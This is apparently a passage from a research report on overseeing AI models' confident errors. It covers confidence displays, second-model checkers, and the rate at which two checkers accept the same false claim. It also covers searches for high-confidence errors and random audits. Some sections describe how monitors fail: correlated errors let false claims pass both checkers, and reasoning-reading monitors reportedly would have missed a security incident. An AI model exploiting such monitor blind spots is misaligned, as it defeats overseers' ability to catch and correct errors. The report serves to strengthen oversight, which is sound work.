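Another option is to show people how often the AI was right on cases like the current one. Wang and four co-authors (2026) recommend this for doctors in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, citing a 272-person experiment reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). They write that showing people a system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did, and that this record was especially valuable when the AI was confident and wrong. The experiment's results do not support this last claim.

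Participants read census details about a person, such as age, education and job, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases they judged 40 more, and learned after each one whether they had been right. One group worked without AI. The other four groups saw the prediction of a model that was right on 80% of the cases, either alone or with its overall accuracy, its confidence, or its accuracy on similar people.

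Behzad and colleagues produced the similar-case figure by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. The second model sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the first model had been right about the relevant group.

People working alone scored 78.0%. The average was 79.0% with the AI's prediction alone, 79.6% with its overall accuracy added, 82.5% with its confidence added and 81.5% with its record on similar cases added. Only confidence and the record on similar cases significantly improved on working alone, by 4.5 and 3.5 percentage points, or between one and two more correct answers out of 40. Confidence scores did at least as well as the record on similar cases.

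The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these eight so that its confidence was suitably low on four and misleadingly high on the other four. On the four confident errors, showing people the AI's confidence multiplied their odds of following its prediction by 2.8, compared with showing the prediction alone. Showing the similar-case figure multiplied the odds by 1.9. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not.

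The table restates these results as the approximate percentage of the time that a participant of average age and practice score would follow the AI, based on Behzad and colleagues' fitted model.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong and unsure | AI wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 63% | 84% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Confidence | 96% | 50% | 94% |
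| Accuracy on similar cases | 97% | 48% | 91% |

People were worse at catching confident errors when they saw the similar-case figure than when they had no information, though the figure may have misled them slightly less than confidence did. It was most useful when the AI was wrong and unsure.

Even when people could not see the AI's confidence, they followed more of its confident errors than its other errors (84% against 63%). The confidence display could not have influenced them, so the cases must have been harder. If someone's details suggest a high income but they earn little, a human judge will probably guess wrong, as a model would. Hiding the confidence score would therefore remove only part of the problem.

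The experiment did not fairly test how much a good record of past cases could help. The main potential advantage of such a record is that people could use it to find groups of cases where the model is confident but often wrong. The experiment included no such group, because Behzad and colleagues selected only cases where the model's confidence and the similar-case figure were both above 80% or both below it.

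### What people infer from a model's wording

Most chatbot users see neither a confidence score nor a record of past cases, so they must judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence its ordinary prose conveys.

The study used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The questions were chosen to cover the whole range of model confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

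The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. The models' explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the answer more when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of certainty.

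Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. People's trust became better calibrated and their AUROC rose, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%.

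An overseer could still use wording that honestly reflects a model's confidence to decide which answers to pass to an expert. But the model's confident errors will then come with phrases like "I am sure", and the experiment suggests that people will trust those errors more as a result. The models in this study are now old, and the wording of doubt may differ in newer ones.

### Whether people check confident answers less

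People can check a wrong answer and still be fooled, so following wrong advice doesn't mean they failed to check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers, half of them wrong, to eight difficult medical questions and recorded whether participants checked them by clicking the links provided or searching the web.

A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not significantly change how often people clicked links or searched, but a separate score for each step of the reasoning reduced both. People who saw the step scores clicked a link on 31.8% of questions and searched on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no scores. Accuracy was about the same in every group, at 62% to 66%. People seem to have used the step scores as a substitute for outside evidence.

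This is the most direct evidence on checking, but it does not settle whether people check confident answers less. Villavicencio and colleagues compared checking across types of display and between right and wrong answers, but not between answers with high and low confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did compare high and low AI certainty, and found that people were surer of their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. That added confidence might lead people to check less, but this comparison did not measure checking.

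In everyday use, people may check AI answers too rarely for the AI's confidence to make much difference. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot it tested, and the click rate for ChatGPT was about 12%. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check an answer. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking.

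If a rule keeps a model's confident answers away from people, nobody checks them for errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that sent people only the 122 test questions on which the model had low confidence, so the results don't show whether people would have caught the confident errors. On those questions, showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy when the model was right but made no meaningful difference on the 76 questions it got wrong.

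After the experiment, Cohen and colleagues used their RAVEN data to calculate the effect of such a rule. The AI's answer would have stood automatically whenever its highest probability exceeded the next highest by more than 10 percentage points. Otherwise, the participant's answer would have counted. Accuracy in the probability group would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%.

Over that group's 200 answers, the rule would have restored 23 right answers that participants had rejected. It would also have overruled five of their 30 corrections, putting back errors they had caught. That is a net improvement if all mistakes are equally bad, but no later reviewer would see the five restored errors.

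### How showing confidence can still help

There is good evidence that accurate confidence scores improve people's decisions. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then reconsidered each answer after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right half the time and was labeled high, medium or low confidence.

People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice was labelled low confidence. It rose by only 2 points when right advice was labelled low confidence or wrong advice was labelled high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues also measured how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, relative to how often they kept it. The score was 0.46 when the wrong advice was labelled high confidence, 0.14 when it was labelled low and 0.07 when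 it was labelled medium.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they apply the word to single answers. They therefore count every confident error as miscalibrated, even though a calibrated model still makes some. This means the 20-point gain comes from a set of answers with no confident errors, which no real model could guarantee. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

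The income experiment shows more clearly how confidence scores can help on average and still make confident errors harder to catch. By the approximate rates in the table above, participants who saw the AI's confidence each got about 1.2 more answers right on the 32 cases where the AI was right, because they rejected good advice less often. They also got about 0.5 more right on the four cases where the AI was wrong and unsure, but about 0.4 fewer right on the four confident errors. The net gain is about 1.3 answers out of 40, close to the improvement that Behzad and colleagues measured.

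These figures weight every mistake equally. If each confident error did about four and a half times as much harm as any other mistake, the whole gain would be cancelled. That could happen where people act on confident answers immediately and discover mistakes late.

Because people tend to reject good advice, exaggerating an AI's confidence can be useful. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) reports that showing an AI as more confident than it was improved people's final answers across four kinds of task. Given the results on confident errors, the same exaggeration would probably make such errors harder to catch.

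*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of reducing reliance on a language model's advice, with 400 people. All three reduced over-reliance, but they generally did not make people better at choosing which advice to follow.

Some people are good at resisting bad advice. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) switched from a right answer to an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and missed only 3.9% of the chances for an AI to correct them. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of the chances to be corrected.

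## A second model as checker

People miss many of an AI's confident errors and rarely have time to check all its answers. A second AI model can check every answer. In several experiments, a second model helped reveal errors that were not detected from the first model's confidence. But if both models make the same mistake, the check will miss it. In a study of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

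### Why another model may catch the error

A model that has firmly learned a falsehood may process it internally much like a truth, but a model from another company, trained on different data, may never have learned it.

Tan and colleagues measured how often two models share wrong answers that each repeats every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. On the rest, Llama may have answered correctly, given a different wrong answer, or varied its answers. Any of these would have warned an overseer who compared the two models.

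To use this difference, the researchers gave the first model's question and answer to a second model, the *verifier*. They trained a probe on the verifier's activations to predict whether the answer was wrong, then combined it with a probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model's probe) + λ × (score from the verifier's probe).

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, was set to the value that worked best on a separate set of examples. The table shows AUROCs for separating self-consistent errors from correct answers. Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

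| Model that answered | SciQ, own probe | SciQ, both probes | TriviaQA, own probe | TriviaQA, both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The verifier raised the AUROC in all eight cases, by 0.08 on average. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average gain was 0.06.

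In all of these tests the verifier was larger than the answering model, so the gain may come from greater ability as well as different training. A smaller comparison suggests that ability matters more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 or 0.85, and verifiers with 70 billion or more raised it to 0.87 or 0.88. At either size, using a verifier from another model family instead of the same one added only about 0.01. With the largest Qwen verifier, the best weight λ was 1, so the first model's own activations added nothing.

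### Scoring an answer by the verifier's surprise

Training these probes requires examples that someone has already marked as right or wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a method that requires none. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer once, without writing anything, and assigns a probability to each token of the answer. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the *cross-model perplexity* is

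exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ).

The score is higher when the verifier gives the answer's tokens lower probabilities. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 scores 1.25, and one with a probability of 0.02 scores 50. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 scores 10. In one example, Llama-3-8B wrongly answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gave "1942" a low probability, so the score was high.

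The same reading gives the *cross-model entropy*, which measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over possible next tokens at each point in the answer. It is high when the verifier has no clear prediction for the next token, regardless of which token the first model wrote.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven small models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, versus 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. It did better in 12 of 15 pairs. The gains were largest where the first model's confidence was uninformative. OLMo-7B's entropy on its own answers had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on those answers had an AUROC of 0.90.

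The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the averages were 0.62 for cross-model perplexity and 0.58 for the model's own entropy. On TriviaQA without supporting text, the model's own entropy did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75.

The next table compares several methods on pairs in which the verifier was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first model.

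| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA, with text | TriviaQA, without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the verifier if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing with the verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model's answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

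Asking the verifier directly, the most obvious way to use a second model, barely worked. These verifiers were small and were not specifically trained as judges, so larger models may do better.

Having the verifier answer the question itself worked better than cross-model perplexity on all four sets of questions, but writing an answer takes more compute than reading one. The improvement was largest on GSM8K, where the first model writes out its working. A verifier that reads this working may find each token likely because it follows from earlier mistakes, while one that solves the problem independently can reach a different result.

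Reasoning can mislead a much more capable checker too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that monitors reading its models' reasoning would have missed one serious security incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the real systems under attack were simulated.

Cross-model perplexity also fails when the verifier has the same knowledge gaps as the model it checks. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA, Qwen's perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions. A correct answer that is worded unusually can also get a high perplexity, which gives the overseer a false alarm.

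### The answers a model is surest of

An AUROC over all answers includes many errors that the first model was already unsure about. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at the answers a model repeated most consistently.

One study sampled several answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning. A model's *self-disagreement* is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers. Its *cross-model disagreement* is the average similarity among its own answers minus their average similarity to the other models' answers. Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.98 to each other but only 0.40 to the other models' answers. Its self-disagreement is only 0.02, which makes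 its answers look reliable, but its cross-model disagreement is 0.58.

The researchers pooled answers from ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarization, and selected the 5% with the lowest self-disagreement. Among these, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference shrank as self-disagreement rose, so cross-model disagreement was most useful for detecting errors when the first model's own answers were consistent.

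Some earlier methods saved money by consulting other models only when the first model's answers varied. An overseer who follows that rule won't check the first model's confident errors, where a second model is most needed.

Hamidieh and colleagues also added the two kinds of disagreement and compared the sum with self-disagreement alone. Both methods used ten samples. The sum used two from each of the five models, and self-disagreement used all ten from one model. The sum had a higher average AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

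The method works best when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, because models that are wrong then tend to give different answers. In summarization, good answers can differ too, so disagreement does not indicate an error. The gain was also small on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but the models may also have learned some of the same misconceptions.

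### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

A second model won't flag the first model's mistake if it makes the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it *false agreement* when two checkers accept the same false claim. How often this happens depends on each checker's error rate and on how strongly their errors are correlated.

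Consider only false claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the two errors is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

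Cov(E₁, E₂) = FA − p₁p₂.

The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the first checker accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), the rate of false agreement, where both accept the same false claim, is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If ρ = 0.3, the rate is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2.5%, where 0.300 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two checkers' errors. The rate can never exceed 5%, because the second checker accepts only 5% of false claims.

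| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept, out of 10,000 | Share of the second checker's errors that the first rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 246 | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 500 | 0% |

An overseer who knew only the two error rates and assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 50 errors to pass. With a correlation of 0.3, the true number is almost five times as large.

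### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating false agreement requires someone to know which claims are false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana found a way to prove, without that knowledge, that models share at least some errors. They show each model two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error.

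The *consistency floor* is the share of such pairs in which both models accept both claims. False agreement must be at least this high, because accepting both claims includes accepting the false one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, false agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%.

The floor misses the remaining four because at least one model answered each of them consistently. When "smaller" is correct, a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong about both claims but just as consistent as a model that gets both right. If both models reverse a pair, an overseer who doesn't know the answer sees two consistent models that agree.

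No other statistic based only on the models' verdicts can prove more. If both models accept only "larger" in a pair, their verdicts are the same whichever of the two claims is true, so the verdicts can't distinguish a shared right answer from a shared error. Finding these errors requires outside information, such as the correct answers to a random sample of claims.

The floor is therefore least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves. Their false agreement may still be high, but almost all of it comes from consistent errors, so the floor falls towards zero.

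### Fifteen models checking the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions, whether one text implies another, and whether film reviews were positive. The researchers recorded both the models' yes-or-no answers and the predictions of probes on their activations.

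The models tended to answer "yes", which inflates false agreement, so the researchers adjusted each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as its probe did. After this adjustment, on three of the four datasets with suitable pairs of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. The consistency floor was only 2% to 11%. On the simple facts, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false.

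These percentages would be lower in most real uses, because half of the claims in this test were false. For example, suppose two models jointly accept 30% of false claims and 51% of true ones. If half of all claims are false, 37% of the claims they both accept are false. If only 5% of all claims are false, the figure is 3%, which is just two percentage points below the error rate without the check.

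Probes that read the models' activations did somewhat better than the adjusted outputs. Across all five datasets, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of adjusted outputs. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no less correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs. The term p₁p₂ in the formula fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the term containing the correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

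Pairing models from different families, a common way to avoid shared errors, made little difference here. With one type of probe, it reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, mixing families still reduced false agreement by only 0.9 percentage points with the first type of probe and not at all with the second.

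The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while cutting both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. In this example, a moderate gain in accuracy helps more than a substantial reduction in correlation.

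False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a much wider spread than among family averages. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy and shared errors on material similar to what the models will handle in actual use, rather than assuming that models from different companies fail independently.

Some jointly accepted errors can still be detected. Among the tenth of jointly accepted claims about which the probes were least certain, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. A classifier trained to find shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones. Combining activations from both models worked no better than using those from the better single model. More accurate probes were best at finding the weaker probes' shared errors, with an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar datasets.

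### Better models make more similar mistakes

Improving the models may make their errors more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance, since each question had three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

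More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often two AI models on Helm give the same answer when both are wrong. That rate is about 13 percentage points higher for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models. Coming from the same company adds only about two points. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

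Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this pattern. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, accurate models will agree on that answer and appear to share an error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If two models would choose the same option with probability c, and independent models of the same accuracy would do so with probability e, then

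similarity = (c − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree about 81.3% of the time, because they would both be right on 81% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone does not seem to explain the trend. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

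Shared errors also affect how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-text answers from other models without showing them the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

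Kim and colleagues tested a simpler kind of judge, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had missed.

### Why a useful checker can still approve many errors

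The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found does not contradict the 60% agreement on Helm, because the two figures count different things. The 9.6% is a share of all questions on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those the second model answered correctly, whereas the 60% is a share of only the questions that both models got wrong. If the second model was wrong on 16% of the first model's consistent errors and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. Tan and colleagues also used free-text questions, which allow many more wrong answers than the three on Helm, and counted only errors that the second model repeated every time.

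Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's task makes agreement even more likely. The models accept or reject a claim written by someone else, so two models that are both wrong about it must agree. A model may also accept a claim that it would never have produced itself. This task is closer to checking another model's answer, although the study used fixed claims rather than answers written by one of the models.

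The studies with encouraging results mostly report AUROC, which can look good even when many errors pass both models. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers at 99% confidence, of which 1,000 are wrong. A second model rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.75, about the same as cross-model perplexity achieved on MMLU, but 400 wrong answers still pass both models.

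If the overseer reviews everything the second model rejects, they check 10,500 answers and find 600 errors. That is about one error in every 18 answers, compared with one in a hundred if they had picked answers at random. Both models approve the other 400 errors, so the overseer has no reason to review them under this method.

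## Searching for errors among the confident answers

Even a second model misses some confident errors. An overseer can still look for them by checking confident answers at random, but researchers have developed searches that try to find more errors with the same labour. In a simulation on cancer records, a better choice of patients reduced the share that clinicians had to review from 62% to 45%.

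### Paying people to beat a classifier

In the oldest approach, people search for errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) borrowed the term "unknown unknowns" from the American politician Donald Rumsfeld to describe confident errors. They worked on two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content.

Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier passes one of them as harmless. Someone would have to read roughly 20,000 pages to find that error.

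Attenberg and colleagues instead invited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. In early versions, most workers sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was mistaken. The researchers therefore set a separate task for each kind of error and paid larger bonuses for more confident errors. Workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus a bonus that reached 50 cents for a page the classifier got wrong with full confidence. Trusted reviewers judged each page.

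The adult-content classifier misclassified more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted to challenge it, and the hate-speech classifier misclassified 27%. When reviewers instead checked pages drawn equally from every level of confidence, they found errors in 16% and 9%, respectively. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the reviewers' sample were pages it had only narrowly misclassified.

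These yields somewhat overstate how productive the game was, because workers saw the classifier's decision before they submitted a page, and nobody counted the pages they looked at and rejected. The results also can't show how common such errors are, because workers chose the pages. A new classifier trained on some of the errors did well on the others, so the workers had found whole kinds of page that the original classifier missed.

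*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a later method that gives workers a better idea of where to look. The method approximates a model's confident predictions with simple rules, shows workers one rule at a time, and challenges them to find exceptions.

### Deciding which group to sample next

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an automated way to choose what to check. Its example is a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly in these photographs, so the classifier may ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label white dogs as cats with high confidence. Once a search has found one such error, it can look for more among similar photographs.

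The method takes all the answers above a confidence threshold and sorts them into groups with similar features and confidence. Each group is described by a short rule, such as the presence of a certain patch of colour. The method then chooses which group to sample. This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines because it resembles a gambler's choice of how to divide a limited number of plays among machines with unknown payouts.

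The search begins by checking one random answer from each group. After that, it always samples the group with the highest score, which in simplified form is

errors found per check + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of checks in that group and N is the number in all groups. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so the search does not give up on a group too early. Suppose ten checks in group A found four errors and two checks in group B found none. A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 1.58, so the search samples B. If three more checks there find nothing, B's score falls to 1.04, below A's 1.14, and the search returns to A. The full method also subtracts the cost of each check and gives older results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked answers.

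Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, product reviews and photographs of cats and dogs, with a limit of checking 20% of the confident answers. On the photographs, the method came closer to the best possible search than checking at random, checking the least confident answers first, or checking the photographs least like the training data. It often checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training photographs, and seldom checked white cats, which the training photographs included.

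The test was favourable in two ways. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the problem by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data, so there was a group of errors to find. They also counted any answer with a confidence score above 0.65 as confident, but few overseers would accept an answer at that level without checking it.

### Many errors of one kind

Bansal and Weld (2018) object in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that a search may keep finding the same mistake if it returns to wherever it last succeeded. When they applied the bandit method to photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors it found were striped tabby cats near a cage. Further examples of the same mistake add little to what the overseer learned from the first.

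Their alternative scores a search by how much of the data its errors help explain. For each confident answer x, they take its similarity to the nearest error found so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply it by the model's confidence in x. The *coverage* is the sum of these products over all confident answers. Suppose there are two groups of five answers, all with confidence 0.9, and an error in either group has a similarity of 0.8 to every answer in its own group and 0 to every answer in the other. Finding the first error adds 5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 3.6. A second, nearly identical error adds almost nothing, while an error in the other group adds another 3.6.

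A search designed to maximize coverage achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit method on four datasets. Its coverage was about 61% of what a similar search could achieve if it were given the location of every error in advance.

A search can achieve high coverage without finding confident errors. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that coverage rewards any error near confident answers, even if the model was unsure of the wrong answer. When they repeated the test many times, checking the least confident answers first produced higher coverage than the search designed to increase coverage.

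They also raise a more basic problem. A search that finds ten errors in 100 answers given at 0.9 confidence has found only what calibration predicts. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number that confidence predicts:

discovery ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − c),

where the sum runs over the checked answers and c is the confidence in each. Finding 20 errors in those 100 answers would give a ratio of 2.

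*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) applied this standard to three image classifiers after their confidence was rescaled on separate images. On two of them, the bandit and coverage searches found about as many errors as predicted, no better than random checks. On the third, both searches found about twice as many errors as predicted, but so did random checks, because the classifier was trained on colour photographs and tested on grey ones. None of the searches seemed to get stuck in one area, which counts against the objection about tabby cats.

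The paper's own search used a technique from attacks on classifiers and did better. It measures how much an image must change before the classifier labels it differently, and picks images that need much less change than others with the same confidence. On the cat and dog photographs, it found about four times as many errors as predicted in its first 20 checks and more than twice as many in its first 50.

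A search can find more errors than random checks at the same confidence if the model is overconfident on some group of answers that the search can identify, even when the model is calibrated on average. If a model were calibrated within every group the search could distinguish, the search would be expected to find errors at the same rate as those random checks.

### What a random audit can establish

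Random checks find few confident errors, but they can measure how many there are. If a fraction p of the confident answers is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If an overseer checks n answers and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 300 checks with no errors, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000. If the audit does find errors, the limit is higher, as the table shows.

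| Errors found | Upper limit after 300 checks | Upper limit after 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

If a model is calibrated at 99% confidence, checking 300 of its answers at that confidence will find three errors on average, so the audit will usually fail to show that the error rate is below 1%. It can still show whether the rate is close to 1% or much higher.

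Each check of a confident answer leaves one fewer for a doubtful answer. The model from the earlier example gives 700,000 answers at 0.99 confidence, 200,000 at 0.90 and 100,000 at 0.50. An overseer who can make 300,000 checks can check every answer in the two less confident groups and correct 70,000 errors. If the overseer moves 3,000 of those checks from the 0.90 group to the 0.99 group, they miss about 300 errors and find about 30, so about 270 more errors remain.

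Losing 270 corrections seems reasonable because the audit shows the overseer whether the confidence can be trusted. Thirty errors in 3,000 checks imply an error rate between about 0.7% and 1.4%, or between 4,700 and 10,000 errors in the whole tier. If the audit found 90 errors instead, the estimate for the tier would be about 21,000, and the overseer would know to lower the tier's confidence or review more of its answers.

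To prevent as much harm as possible, the overseer should check the answers with the largest (1 − c) × harm, where c is the model's confidence and harm is the damage an error would do. An answer with 0.99 confidence is worth checking before one with 0.90 only if an error in it would do more than ten times as much harm. This rule assumes that the confidence is accurate, but the audit is meant to test that assumption.

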